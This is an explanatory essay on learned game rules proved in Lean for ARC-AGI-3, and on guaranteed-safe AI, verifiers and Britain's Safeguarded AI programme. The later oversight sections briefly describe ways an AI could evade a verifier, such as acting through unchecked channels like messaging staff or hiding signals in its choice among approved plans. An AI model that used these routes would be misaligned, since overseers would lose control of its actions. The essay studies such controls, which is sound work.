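When a program finds a winning plan, an agent can try the plan in the game and stop at the first wrong prediction. Twin does this, and so does Lehmann and colleagues' Tycho.

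A claim that no winning plan exists can't be tested like this and needs a proof, because any number of failed attempts leaves other sequences untried. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games and proves such claims in Lean, a language for mathematics and programming. A small program called the Lean kernel checks every step of a proof. The system works in three stages.

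**Explore and prototype.** A language model plays the game and writes short hypotheses about it. Each hypothesis has a claim in plain language, a condition for when it applies, the transitions that support it, and a Python function that returns "true", "false" or "not applicable" for any transition. After each batch of moves, software runs every function on every recorded transition. If a hypothesis fails, the model must revise or withdraw it before making another move. Across the 25 public games, the model wrote 742 hypotheses and withdrew 143.

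To structure and simplify the remaining hypotheses, the model rewrites them as types of object and rules about them. It can split a complicated part into simpler ones, build a part from existing ones, merge several rules into one, or divide a rule that is too general. These operations come from category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together, and Lean checks each one.

A merged rule must give the same verdicts as the old rules on the recorded transitions. Records of legal play contain no negative examples, so a rule that accepts everything could pass this test. The system therefore also generates up to 120 corrupted transitions per game, for example by attaching the result of one move to another. The new rules must reject every corrupted transition that the old rules rejected.

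In LP85, a puzzle in which buttons move coloured tiles, the model wrote 11 hypotheses about four kinds of button. It then merged them into one rule, that pressing a button rearranges the tiles. The merged rule rejected all 55 corrupted transitions that the 11 hypotheses had rejected, and 21 more.

The model translates the objects and rules into Lean definitions and writes proofs about them. Lean first replays the winning games to check that the definitions reproduce what happened.

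### A puzzle that cannot be won

The first level of LP85 has 20 coloured tiles on a closed belt. One button moves every tile one place clockwise, and another moves them one place anticlockwise. The player wins when a yellow tile is in a marked slot. Only one tile is yellow, and five clicks can bring it to the slot.

Now suppose that someone paints the yellow tile a different colour. Let $y(s)$ be the number of yellow tiles in state $s$. The proof that no one can win has four steps:

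1. At the start there are no yellow tiles, so $y(s_0)=0$.
2. A button only rearranges the tiles, and a click anywhere else leaves them as they are. If a click takes the game from $s$ to $s'$, then $y(s')=y(s)$.
3. The count therefore stays at 0 after one click, two clicks, or any other number.
4. To win, the player needs a yellow tile in the slot, so $y(s)$ would have to be at least 1. No sequence of clicks can achieve this.

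These few lines cover infinitely many sequences, but they depend on two learned rules, that clicks only rearrange tiles and that the slot needs a yellow tile. If the real game had a button that repainted tiles, step 2 would be false, but Lean would still accept the proof because the learned rules contain no such button. The proof is relative to the model, so it holds for the real game if the learned rules are right, but it does not establish whether they are.

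Merging the rules made such proofs easier to write. A proof from the 11 separate hypotheses needs an argument for each kind of button, whereas one argument covers every button under the merged rule. Pan and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 settle 34 LP85 puzzles three times with each version of the rules. For puzzles that had lost the goal colour, the typical proof was 28 lines with the merged rule and about 76 without it.

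### How closely the formal rules match the games

The system won all 183 levels of the public games, and Lean could replay a winning run of each. The final models had a median of six object types and ten rules per game. Lean contains 220 of the 283 rules, and the rest are in Python or outside the formal model. In LP85, for example, the rules for the bar that shows the remaining moves are in Python. The replay therefore checks only the parts of the game that the Lean model represents, and it covers only known transitions.

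Pan and colleagues used new transitions to test the learned rules of three games:

| Game | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LP85 | Rearranged tiles, same rules | Predicted the next layout in all 4,160 cases |
| FT09 | Clicks followed a different rule | Rejected all 4,031 transitions |
| LS20 | New screens, including one altered level | Accepted at least 99.4% of valid transitions |

In FT09, the learned rules detected that the game had changed. The change was easy to notice because each click altered 110 or 146 cells instead of 38. A rule change that affected only unusual positions would be a harder test.

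The LS20 result shows that simplifying the rules can correct them as well as shorten them. The original hypotheses accepted only 67 to 70 per cent of the same valid transitions. They deducted energy for walking into a wall only on the two levels where the agent had walked into one. The simplified rule deducted it on every level, as the real game does.

### Proving that a level costs too much to win

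The impossibility experiments used SC25, a game in which the player moves a block to an exit. The player can also cast spells that change the block's size, teleport it or fire a shot. Most actions use part of a budget, and collecting fuel returns ten units. Pan and colleagues rearranged two levels and set each budget one unit below the minimum needed to win. They found the minimum by exhaustively searching the game's own code.

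A proof that a level is too expensive needs a lower limit on the cost of every possible win. It assigns each state $w$ a number $V(w)$, which must never overestimate the remaining cost. For every legal action $a$ that leads from $w$ to $w'$, this requires

$$V(w) \le \text{cost}(w,a) + V(w'),$$

and $V$ must be at most 0 when the player has won. Adding up these inequalities along any winning sequence gives

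$$V(w_0) \le \text{total cost}.$$

If $V(w_0)$ is 19 and the budget is 18, the player can't win.

In an invented example, a corridor's exit is four steps away and each step costs 1. Let $V$ be the number of steps left, which starts at 4 and falls by 1 with each step, so every win costs at least 4. If the real corridor has an undiscovered trapdoor that leads straight to the exit for 1, the inequality fails there, because 4 is greater than 1 + 0. The proof is still correct for the learned rules, which don't include the trapdoor.

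Pan and colleagues compared their system with two language models that had ordinary coding tools, running each three times per level:

| System | Lean proofs of impossibility | Correct minimum cost | Correct after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic World Model (using Claude Opus 5.5) | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

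The first column exaggerates the difference. After each attempt, the researchers asked the Algebraic World Model for a Lean proof and gave it a general template. They let the other two models choose any form of argument, so those runs don't show whether they could have written a Lean proof if asked. The minimum costs are a fairer comparison. On one level, GPT-6 Astra found a route that cost 22 and treated it as the cheapest, but the minimum was 19.

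### Valid proofs from wrong rules

Two of the six proofs gave the wrong minimum cost because the learned rules left out moves that the real game allows:

| | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 18 | 35 |
| True minimum cost | 19 | 36 |
| Minimum in the first proof | 20 | 47 |
| Learned rule | Growing onto fuel doesn't collect it | Shots have a limited range |
| Real rule | Growing onto fuel collects it | Terrain had blocked the shot |
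| Minimum in the new proof | 19 | 37 |

The new figure for level 5 counts as correct because that run counted one unit for the final move, which uses none in the game. The agent had no chance to discover this on a level that nobody can win.

On level 4, the agent had tested fuel by walking onto it. The game checks for fuel under only one quarter of a large block when it walks, but under the whole block when it grows. The most efficient route shrinks the block and regrows it over the fuel, so an agent that had tried only walking would miss it. On level 5, the agent saw one shot fail and chose the wrong explanation.

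Both proofs had correct conclusions, since nobody can win with 18 or 35 units. But with the same rules, the first proof would have been wrong for a budget of 19, and the second for any budget from 36 to 46. A correct conclusion, like a win, therefore doesn't show that the learned rules are correct.

Pan and colleagues then told the agent in each of these runs that a lower-cost win existed, without revealing its cost, the route or the faulty rule. They also instructed it to look for rules that might be too strict and test them in the game. In both runs, the agent found the mistake and produced a new proof within four more attempts. GPT-6 Astra also corrected both of its wrong minimum costs after similar feedback, though without proofs, so a formal model isn't essential for this kind of repair. The feedback came from an exhaustive search of the real game, which would not be available for a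 game whose code is hidden.

Lean could not have supplied this feedback. In another experiment, the researchers planted errors to test their checks. The checks caught all 12 invalid proofs, all three disagreements between the Python and Lean rules, and all six theorems that were true only because their assumptions could never hold. They caught none of the 18 wrong rules and none of the six theorems about the wrong goal or an outdated version of the model.

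### When a proof carries over to the game

Learned rules can allow transitions that the real game forbids or omit transitions that it allows, and each error affects a different kind of claim. In *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, Aineto and Scala (2024) call a model sound if it contains only real transitions, and complete if it contains every real transition.

| Learned model | What it may get wrong | If it contains a plan | If it contains no plan |
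|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Omits real moves | The plan works in the game | The game may still have one |
| Complete | Includes impossible moves | The plan may fail in the game | The game has none either |

Juba and colleagues' cautious learners produce sound models. The model that allowed walking through an unlocked door only in daylight would wrongly imply that nobody can leave the room at night. A complete model would have to allow walking through the door at night until the data included a failed attempt.

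Aineto and Scala's method keeps the strictest and the loosest rules that fit the records. It relaxes the strictest rules after successful actions and tightens the loosest after failed ones. If the two versions become identical, this proves that the learner has found the true rules, provided that those rules have the simple form the method assumes and the learner sees the full state.

For impossibility proofs, Pan and colleagues use a weaker condition than completeness. A model is a sufficient cover if it can reproduce, step by step, every cheapest winning sequence in the real game. It may leave out any other move. The reason this is enough takes only a few lines:

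1. Suppose the model has no winning sequence, but the real game does.
2. The real game then has a cheapest winning sequence.
3. Because the model is a sufficient cover, the same sequence also wins in the model.
4. This contradicts the first step, so the real game has no winning sequence either.

The rules behind the minimum of 20 failed this condition because they could not reproduce the cheapest route, which collects fuel by growing.

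Play alone may not establish that a model is a sufficient cover, because the condition concerns winning sequences the agent hasn't found. If the agent had already won the level, it wouldn't be trying to prove that winning is impossible. Once the model is proved unwinnable, the condition is equivalent to the level being unwinnable, so someone who can't tell whether the level is winnable can't tell whether the condition holds. An unwinnable level has no winning sequences to reproduce, so the condition holds automatically, whereas if the level is winnable, the model must have missed the optimal win and the condition fails.

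A practical check has to use a stronger condition. Pan and colleagues used the game's code to generate every transition possible within the budget, then checked that the conditions in each proof, such as inequalities, held for all of them. Five of the six proofs passed, including the two repaired ones. The researchers first had to extend the three level 5 proofs to cover real moves that the learned rules had left out.

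The sixth proof failed even though its minimum cost of 19 was correct. Its rules let the block collect fuel in places where the game doesn't allow it, and left out a refund that the game gives. The correct minimum cost was therefore weak evidence that the proof described the real game.

Anyone who has the game's code can search it directly to decide whether a level is winnable, without learned rules. An agent that lacks the code can only test the rules that a proof depends on, and it can use the list of those rules to decide where to look. Pan and colleagues planted one wrong rule in otherwise accurate models of SC25 and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a real transition that contradicted the model.

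| Information given to Claude | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All the rules and the evidence for them | 16 of 42 | 1 of 21 |
| Also which rules the proof used | 29 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Which rule was wrong | 30 of 42 | 5 of 21 |

On level 4, the list helped almost as much as naming the faulty rule. On level 5, Claude usually failed even when it knew which rule was wrong and had 5,000 moves to find a counterexample.

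## The argument that readable rules would help people oversee AI systems

If an AI system plans with rules that people can read, an overseer may be able to check its plans before it carries them out. Suppose a warehouse robot has a written model of how boxes, doors and forklifts move. An overseer could run a planned route through the model, see that the robot would block a fire exit, and reject the route. The overseer could also have software reject every route that would block a fire exit.

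The argument has four premises:

1. People can read the system's account of its environment.
2. The system acts through that account.
3. The account is accurate wherever a mistake could cause harm.
4. The account contains the terms needed to define harm.

The check can fail if any of these assumptions is false. For example, a robot that doesn't plan with its model might block a fire exit even though the model predicts a clear route. If the model has no term for a fire exit, the overseer can't write the ban on blocking one.

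### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a general approach to AI safety with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier tries to prove that the system meets the specification, or at least to put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Like the proofs about ARC-AGI-3 games, these guarantees hold only relative to the world model.

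They argue that testing alone can't provide this kind of assurance. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT over several months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

The approach doesn't require people to understand the AI system itself, because the verifier can check the system's outputs. Nor do people have to follow the proof, since a program of a few hundred lines can check it. But they do need good reason to trust the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide:

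| Part | A weak version | A stronger version | The most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Models proved to agree with the laws of physics |
| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | Parts that AI writes and people audit | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Unsystematic tests | A proven limit on the probability of failure | A proof short enough for people to check |

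Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and propose replacing most neural networks in powerful deployed systems with ordinary code. They argue that networks are good at learning because training can improve the weights in small steps, but that this advantage ends when training does, and a conventional program could then do the same job. An advanced AI might write its knowledge out as code, much as a physicist writes down a law of motion, or a second AI might extract the knowledge from the first one's weights. Each program would come with a proof that it meets a specification, and secure hardware would block any program without one.

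Extraction has worked on small problems. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated method that turned a network trained to add numbers into Python code. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The work on OthelloGPT is less encouraging, because many of the network's neurons had no good readable description.

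Tegmark and Omohundro call their proposal the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). They reason from a theorem of Kurt Gödel that if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a hostile AI may find it. This shows at most that a safe formal system has a proof of its safety, not that anyone could find the proof in a reasonable time or that the formal system matches the physical one.

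### A Pong player that provably never loses

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, carried out a small version of this plan. They turned a neural network that played a simplified Pong into a decision tree, and then checked the tree with a solver. Their method, VIPER, works like this:

1. The network plays some games, and VIPER records each position and the network's move.
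2. VIPER trains a decision tree to copy those moves.
3. The tree plays, which may lead to positions the network never reached. VIPER records what the network would have done in each.
4. VIPER adds these positions to the collection and trains a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best one.

The tree can't copy every move perfectly, so VIPER gives each position $s$ the weight

$$V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

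Here $V(s)$ is the network's estimate of the total reward from that position, and $Q(s,a)$ is its estimate if it makes move $a$ first. The difference between $V(s)$ and the lowest $Q(s,a)$ is how much reward the worst move would lose. The weight is therefore high in a position where one mistake loses the game and zero where every move is equally good.

In the simplified game, a ball bounces off the top and sides of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high. The player moves an 8-unit paddle along the bottom and loses if the ball gets past it. VIPER produced a tree with only 31 nodes (questions and final choices) that played perfectly in tests.

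Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that the tree could never lose. They only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same reasoning then applies to the next bounce. They wrote the ball's motion and the tree's choices as mathematical constraints and used the solver Z3 to search for a case where the ball didn't return in time.

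The solver Z3 found a case where the player loses. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The researchers found two separate repairs, which were to add a question at the top of the decision tree that led to a safer move in these positions, or to make the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, Z3 proved that the player never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

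The proof applies to the tree, not the network it came from. The network didn't lose in the case that Z3 found, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it would lose in others. Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to use the tree to play.

The tree also describes a strategy rather than the rules of the game, which the researchers had written themselves for the simplified version. For the Atari version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that got a perfect score, but the researchers couldn't prove that it would always play perfectly, because they had no model of how the game worked. They could check only that small changes in the position wouldn't change the tree's move. Learned rules could supply the missing model, though the proof would then depend on those rules being right.

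Later work extended the method. *MoËT* (2019) combines several trees into one player, and *MAVIPER* (2022) trains trees for settings with several agents.

### When a model is too large to read

The tree for simplified Pong is small enough for a person to read in full. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes, and it still scored slightly lower than the network (4,014 against 4,189). A reader could follow any one path through that tree but would struggle to judge the tree as a whole.

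Dalrymple and colleagues accept that readability and accuracy can conflict. They doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself be an AGI. They suggest listing what people might do instead of predicting what people will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe whichever of the listed things people do.

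Another answer is to have people read less. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann expects AI to write and check most of the formal work. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, with tools that show them edge cases and counterexamples. But they would still have to judge specifications, which people have done badly in experiments, often approving ones that allowed a robot to lose.

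In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) propose making the learner itself readable. Their program, AlexNot, solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark before ARC-AGI-3, without a neural network. Each puzzle has two to six pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and the solver must find the rule that connects them. AlexNot searches for programs that describe the examples as briefly as possible, so its answer is code that a person can inspect.

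AlexNot solved 13.33 per cent of the public test puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger compared AlexNot's own score with the top three contest results of 2025, but the best language models now do far better on this benchmark. AlexNot's wrong answers are as readable as its right ones, so someone still has to check its answers.

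The general objection to such systems is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson". According to Scientific American, Sutton argued that methods built on hand-written human knowledge have repeatedly lost to methods that use more data and computing power. Many researchers think he exaggerated. Case and Danger propose combining symbolic methods with neural networks, rather than returning to purely symbolic AI. But if the best-performing systems remain unreadable, developers will have a commercial reason to prefer them.

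### Acting through the account

A system can have a readable account of its environment without using it. The Minesweeper agent, for example, kept winning after it wrote down an impossible winning condition, and Tycho's player completed most levels even when its optional programs predicted few grids correctly. An overseer who read either account would have learned little about what the agent would do next.

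The account is tied much more closely to the system's behavior when a planner uses it to choose moves. If someone edits the warehouse robot's model so that a door is locked, a planner that uses the model will look for another route. A robot that wrote its description after choosing its moves might still drive to the door. Overseers could use edits like this to test whether a system relies on its account, much as researchers changed OthelloGPT's internal representation of the board to see whether its moves changed.

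Even then, another part of the system may be able to act without the planner. Dalrymple and colleagues' approach deals with this by putting the check between the AI and the world, so that an action goes ahead only if the verifier approves it. The check doesn't restrict how the AI reasons, but it works only if it covers everything the system can do. If the robot can also send messages to warehouse staff, for example, a check on its routes won't stop it from asking someone to block the exit.

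An AI might also send a hidden signal through its choice among approved plans, for example by picking one of a thousand routes that pass the check. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper who now directs the British programme, suggests that the verifier could also require a proof that the solution is the only one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. But many practical tasks, including most deliveries across a warehouse, have more than one good solution. For these, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the choice can carry.

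An overseer also can't tell from an environment's rules what the system is trying to achieve. Two robots could have the same correct model of the warehouse while one tries to deliver boxes and the other tries to trap the staff. To foresee what a system will do, an overseer needs its plan or its goal as well as its model. The verifier can still enforce a ban on blocking the exit without knowing the robot's goal, because it can reject any route that does so.

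### Errors in the model

Even in games, learned rules can pass their tests and support valid proofs while being wrong. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check its landing software for bugs, but this couldn't guarantee the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk to software.

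Bastani and colleagues' work has the same limitation. They also proved that a three-node tree could keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, but the proof covered only the first ten steps and used simplified physics.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes further, arguing that nobody could prove a general AI safe even if someone built a safe one. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physics changes. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those limits.

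They also point out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They argue that an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans only if accurate models of the world are possible. That reply supports the claim that such models can be accurate, but not that people could read them, because the AI's model might exist only in its weights. VISTA, for instance, won every public ARC-AGI-3 game without writing a program that modeled any of them.

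Proponents don't need a model that predicts everything exactly. Ammann gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50, which can be right without being precise. The robot's model could similarly allow for a forklift moving up to two metres in any direction each second. If a route is safe for all of those movements, it is safe for the one the driver chooses. Such a model is complete in Aineto and Scala's sense, because it includes everything that can happen.

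However, a cautious model may forbid too much. If the model allows for the forklift moving 20 metres each second, the verifier may approve no route, leaving the robot safe but useless. This is the main disagreement between Ammann and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that produced the first draft of the 2024 paper. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build models cautious enough to be safe and still precise enough to be useful. He calls the approach "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. A working system in an open environment would be much better evidence than further argument.

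Shorter plans make the problem easier. If the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a plan proved safe for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With an error rate of one in 1,000 per step, the chance of completing a plan without an error is 99 per cent for ten steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. Ammann therefore suggests approving a system for a short period and checking it again before it continues. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup system when they differ. The main system then only has to stay in situations from which the backup can recover.

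Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but says it would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. That is a fair objection to an unconditional guarantee, but if a guarantee depends on the model, it makes sense to monitor whether the model is right. The greater weakness is that a monitor may detect an error only after a prediction has failed. In an ARC-AGI-3 game this usually wastes one move, but a robot could already have hit someone, which can't be undone.

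### Defining harm

A learner tends to keep the distinctions that help it predict, and these may not be the ones an overseer needs. The warehouse model might treat both people and pallets as "obstacles", because the robot has to steer around both. An overseer then couldn't write a rule that protects people in particular. Someone would have to add the concept of a person and make sure the robot could recognize people through its cameras.

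Even with the right terms, a definition can miss what its author meant. If the specification requires the robot to stay at least a metre from the fire exit, the robot could obey and still push a box against the door. A planner that searches thousands of routes is more likely to find such a gap than a person reading the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues connect such gaps to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also note that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases.

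Proponents therefore start with narrower requirements. Examples from the 2024 paper include requiring that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials and that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens. Ammann adds that a specification doesn't have to cover everything people value, since it can rule out certain dangerous states instead. AI could also help by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict and asking people which one they meant.

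Dickson's main example is also DNA synthesis, but he considers the much harder task of proving that no sequence will harm anyone. He argues that this would require simulating whole human bodies for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A comment on his post objects that nobody needs such a simulation to block particular pathogens. That is true, but a machine that blocks only listed pathogens might still make a new one, which is among the dangers Dickson has in mind.

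### What games have that most other settings lack

Games are unusually well suited to learning and checking rules because their rules stay the same. In many other settings, an AI system changes how the people around it behave. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. A model of earlier traffic could then be wrong even if it was accurate when researchers tested it. An attacker may also look for situations that the model doesn't cover.

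Games are also easier to repeat than road tests. An agent can restart a level thousands of times, and losing does no damage. Road tests cost far more and can hurt people. It takes about three million failure-free miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that a car averages less than one failure per million miles, by the same arithmetic as for rare rules. That figure holds only if conditions stay the same.

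Finally, a game has a referee whose decision settles whether a player has succeeded. An ARC-AGI-3 agent, for example, finds out when it has completed a level. No comparable referee decides whether a chatbot's advice harmed someone, since the effects may take years to appear and people may disagree about them. Dickson makes a similar point about misinformation, noting that a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context.

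### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Software is closer to a game in these respects. It has exact rules, developers can run it many times, and tests can often show whether an intruder got in. The largest project that grew out of this argument now focuses on software.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out its Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024, with Dalrymple as its director. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

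The plan has changed a great deal since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme dropped its work on specialised AI systems because general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably develop the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient to AI, beginning with cybersecurity.

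There is good evidence that formal verification can work there. In an earlier American programme, verified software, including seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems. One of these was a helicopter that carries people. Proofs for larger systems have taken too much human effort, and ARIA wants to find out whether AI can reduce it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight new projects, sharing £22 million, on proofs for software and hardware in real use. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027.

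In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but argues that it can't replace other work on AI safety. A verified firewall can stop an AI from breaking through it, but can't prevent harm from something the AI is allowed to do, such as giving a person bad advice.
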